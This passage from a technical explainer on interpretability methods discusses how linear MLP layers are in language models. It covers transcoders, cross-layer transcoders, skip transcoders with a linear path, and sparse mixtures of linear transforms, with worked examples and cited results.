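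Small errors can also add up across features. Suppose the normalisation in the Pythia-70M experiment sets the average squared length of the layer's output to 1, and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Then 3,000 features with errors just below the threshold of 0.001 could together add an error of almost three times the output's average squared length. The replacement for the layer could therefore be useless even if a high share of features pass.

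Whipp also found that fitting a linear map by gradient descent could make features look less linear than they are. For layer 1 of GPT-2, the map fitted this way explained only 25% of the variance after 3,000 steps, compared with 95% for the exact solution. Gradient descent was slow because some directions in the data vary far more than others. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman also trained their linear connectors step by step, so an exact solution might have had a lower error. Their MLP connectors may have had the same difficulty, so the effect on the loss difference is hard to predict.

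The part of an MLP layer's output that the linear map misses is hard to describe. Whipp added 16 products of weighted sums to each linear map, and in most layers they explained less than one more percentage point of the variance. This doesn't rule out pairwise interactions between features, because 16 products are few for a layer with 768 output entries. Pearce and colleagues needed two squares for each output feature they approximated.

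### Transcoders

Researchers who trace features through an MLP usually replace it with a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda described the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but the second step approximates the MLP's output y instead of the input x:

f = ReLU(Wenc·x + benc)

y ≈ Wdec·f + bdec

As in an SAE, most entries of f are zero. Each entry is a transcoder feature, which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output.

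*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) explains the advantage of replacing an MLP with a transcoder, which is also nonlinear. Two transcoder features in different layers have a fixed connection through the residual stream, leaving aside attention and layer normalisation. A connection through the original MLP has no fixed weight, because it runs through many neurons whose slopes change with the input. If the earlier transcoder feature writes the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the later one reads (1, 0.5), the weight between them is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. An activation of 2 in the earlier feature then always adds 2 to the later feature's score before the ReLU.

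These connections are linear because of how transcoders work, so they are not evidence that the MLP is linear. The encoder does the nonlinear part of the computation. If an MLP detects that features a and b are both present, its transcoder can learn a feature that fires only on the combination, such as ReLU(a + b − 1). The output is a weighted sum of transcoder features, but not of a and b.

Transcoders could still help measure the linear share of the MLP's output. If a transcoder feature always has the same activation as an SAE feature of the residual stream, its contribution to the MLP's output depends linearly on an existing feature. A researcher could count such matches and add up how much of the output they account for.

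### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The approximation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over layers:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) contains the directions that these features write at layer ℓ. If several MLPs in a row only strengthen a feature, one cross-layer feature can reproduce their combined effect.

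All terms except the last use features from earlier layers. Measuring their contribution would show how much of the MLP's output is a weighted sum of features that already existed. This would be a lower estimate of the linear share, since features the model first reads at layer ℓ can also have a linear effect.

Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model, then replaced all its MLPs at once. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. This is a hard test, because they used only prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate from layer to layer, as they did with Balogh's linear maps.

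To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the part of each MLP output that their features miss back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the numbers that layer normalisation divides by. Each feature's score before its threshold is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. As with Golden's frozen matrices, the match is exact only for that prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features to test these sums, the model's responses broadly matched the predictions, with some deviations.

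*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) considers the reconstructions from sparse substitutes too poor to replace layers in practice. But reconstruction error can be misleading here too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a simpler substitute for the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B that keeps only some of the original neurons and applies a trained linear map to their combined output. This substitute had much higher reconstruction error than transcoders but changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence.

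### Adding a linear path

A transcoder is poorly suited to representing the linear part of an MLP. At any token, only the active features respond to a small change in the input, and each writes to the output in a single direction. With 32 active features, small input changes can therefore move the output in at most 32 independent directions, while the linear part of an MLP in Pythia-70M, ½·W2·W1, can move it in all 512.

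Suppose an MLP halves its input. A transcoder can reproduce this exactly with pairs of features that read opposite directions, just as an MLP can with pairs of neurons. But it would need 1,024 features, with about half of them active at every token, which is too many for a network meant to be sparse.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose solved this problem in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) by adding a linear path:

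y ≈ Wdec·f + bdec + Wskip·x

In the example, Wskip halves every entry and no features are needed. These skip transcoders offered a better trade-off between how interpretable the features are and how much the language model's loss increases. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately than SAEs, and the linear path fixes this.

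The size of Wskip does not measure how linear the MLP is, because the same function can be split in different ways. For any weighted sum z of the inputs,

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

The left side uses one feature and no linear path, while the right side puts z in the linear path and uses a different feature. The sparsity penalty favours the left side if z is positive on 2% of tokens, because the left side's feature is then rarely active, and the right side if z is positive on 98% of tokens. The linear path therefore computes whatever would otherwise need features that are active on most tokens.

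Comparing a fitted linear map, a transcoder and a skip transcoder as replacements for the same layer would give a range for the linear share. If they explained 60%, 70% and 85% of the variance respectively, the linear share would be between 15% and 60%. The lower figure is what the linear path adds to the transcoder's features, and the upper figure is what the linear map explains on its own. Either the linear path or the features could explain the 45 percentage points between them. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left the comparison with a fitted linear map to future work.

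The necessary tools now exist for larger models with gated MLPs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides transcoders with and without a linear path for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The linear path is intended to capture features that the MLP only carries through or rotates, so that the sparse features mainly represent what is new or nonlinear. Google DeepMind (2025) released the transcoders in December 2025.

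### Several linear maps instead of one

Another possible substitute for the MLP is Anthropic's sparse mixture of linear transforms, which applies only a few of its matrices to each token. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, give this formula for it:

y ≈ sum over t of φ(e_t·x − b_t)·(U_t·V_t·x)

The direction e_t, the constant b_t and the activation function φ determine how strongly transform t is active, and the matrix U_t·V_t determines what the transform does to the input.

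This could take fewer components than a transcoder, for example in arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders represent addition as a lookup table, with features for individual sums such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Covering all pairs of digits this way takes 100 features. But if a model arranges the ten digits in a circle, adding 9 is a rotation by nine tenths of a turn. Ten transforms, one for each value of the second digit, could then compute the last digit of every sum.

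Each transform has a limited rank, the number of independent directions it can write to. The best mixture found for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, had one transform of rank 512 for every two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. A transform of rank 512 has about as many parameters as 512 transcoder features, so these 31 transforms together have about as many as a transcoder with 2,600 features.

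On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, at the same number of active units. Comparing by active units favours the mixtures, because one active transform can write in hundreds of directions, while an active transcoder feature writes in only one. In an 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also considerably closer than the transcoders' to those of the original MLP, so the mixtures responded more like the original to small changes in the input. This second result depends less on how one counts units.

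The linear path in a skip transcoder is the same on every token, while a mixture can switch its matrices on and off. If one transform were active on all tokens with constant strength, the layer would be linear. The transforms Lindsey and colleagues describe are more selective. One responds to periods and another to Spanish text. If the Spanish transform had a constant strength within Spanish text, its contribution there would be linear. But if φ is a ReLU, the strength depends on x, so the transform multiplies two quantities computed from the input, much like a gated neuron.

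A mixture can also connect SAE features before and after the MLP. The weight between two features through transform t is e·U_t·V_t·d, where d is the direction of the earlier feature and e is the encoder direction of the later one. These weights are fixed, like those of a linear connector, but their effect is scaled by the transform's strength. Lindsey and colleagues found the pairs of features with the largest weights difficult to interpret. They suspect interference, since two features with overlapping directions can have a large weight between them even if they rarely occur together. The connections were easier to interpret when they looked only at the features and transforms active on one prompt, though some seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carries a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.
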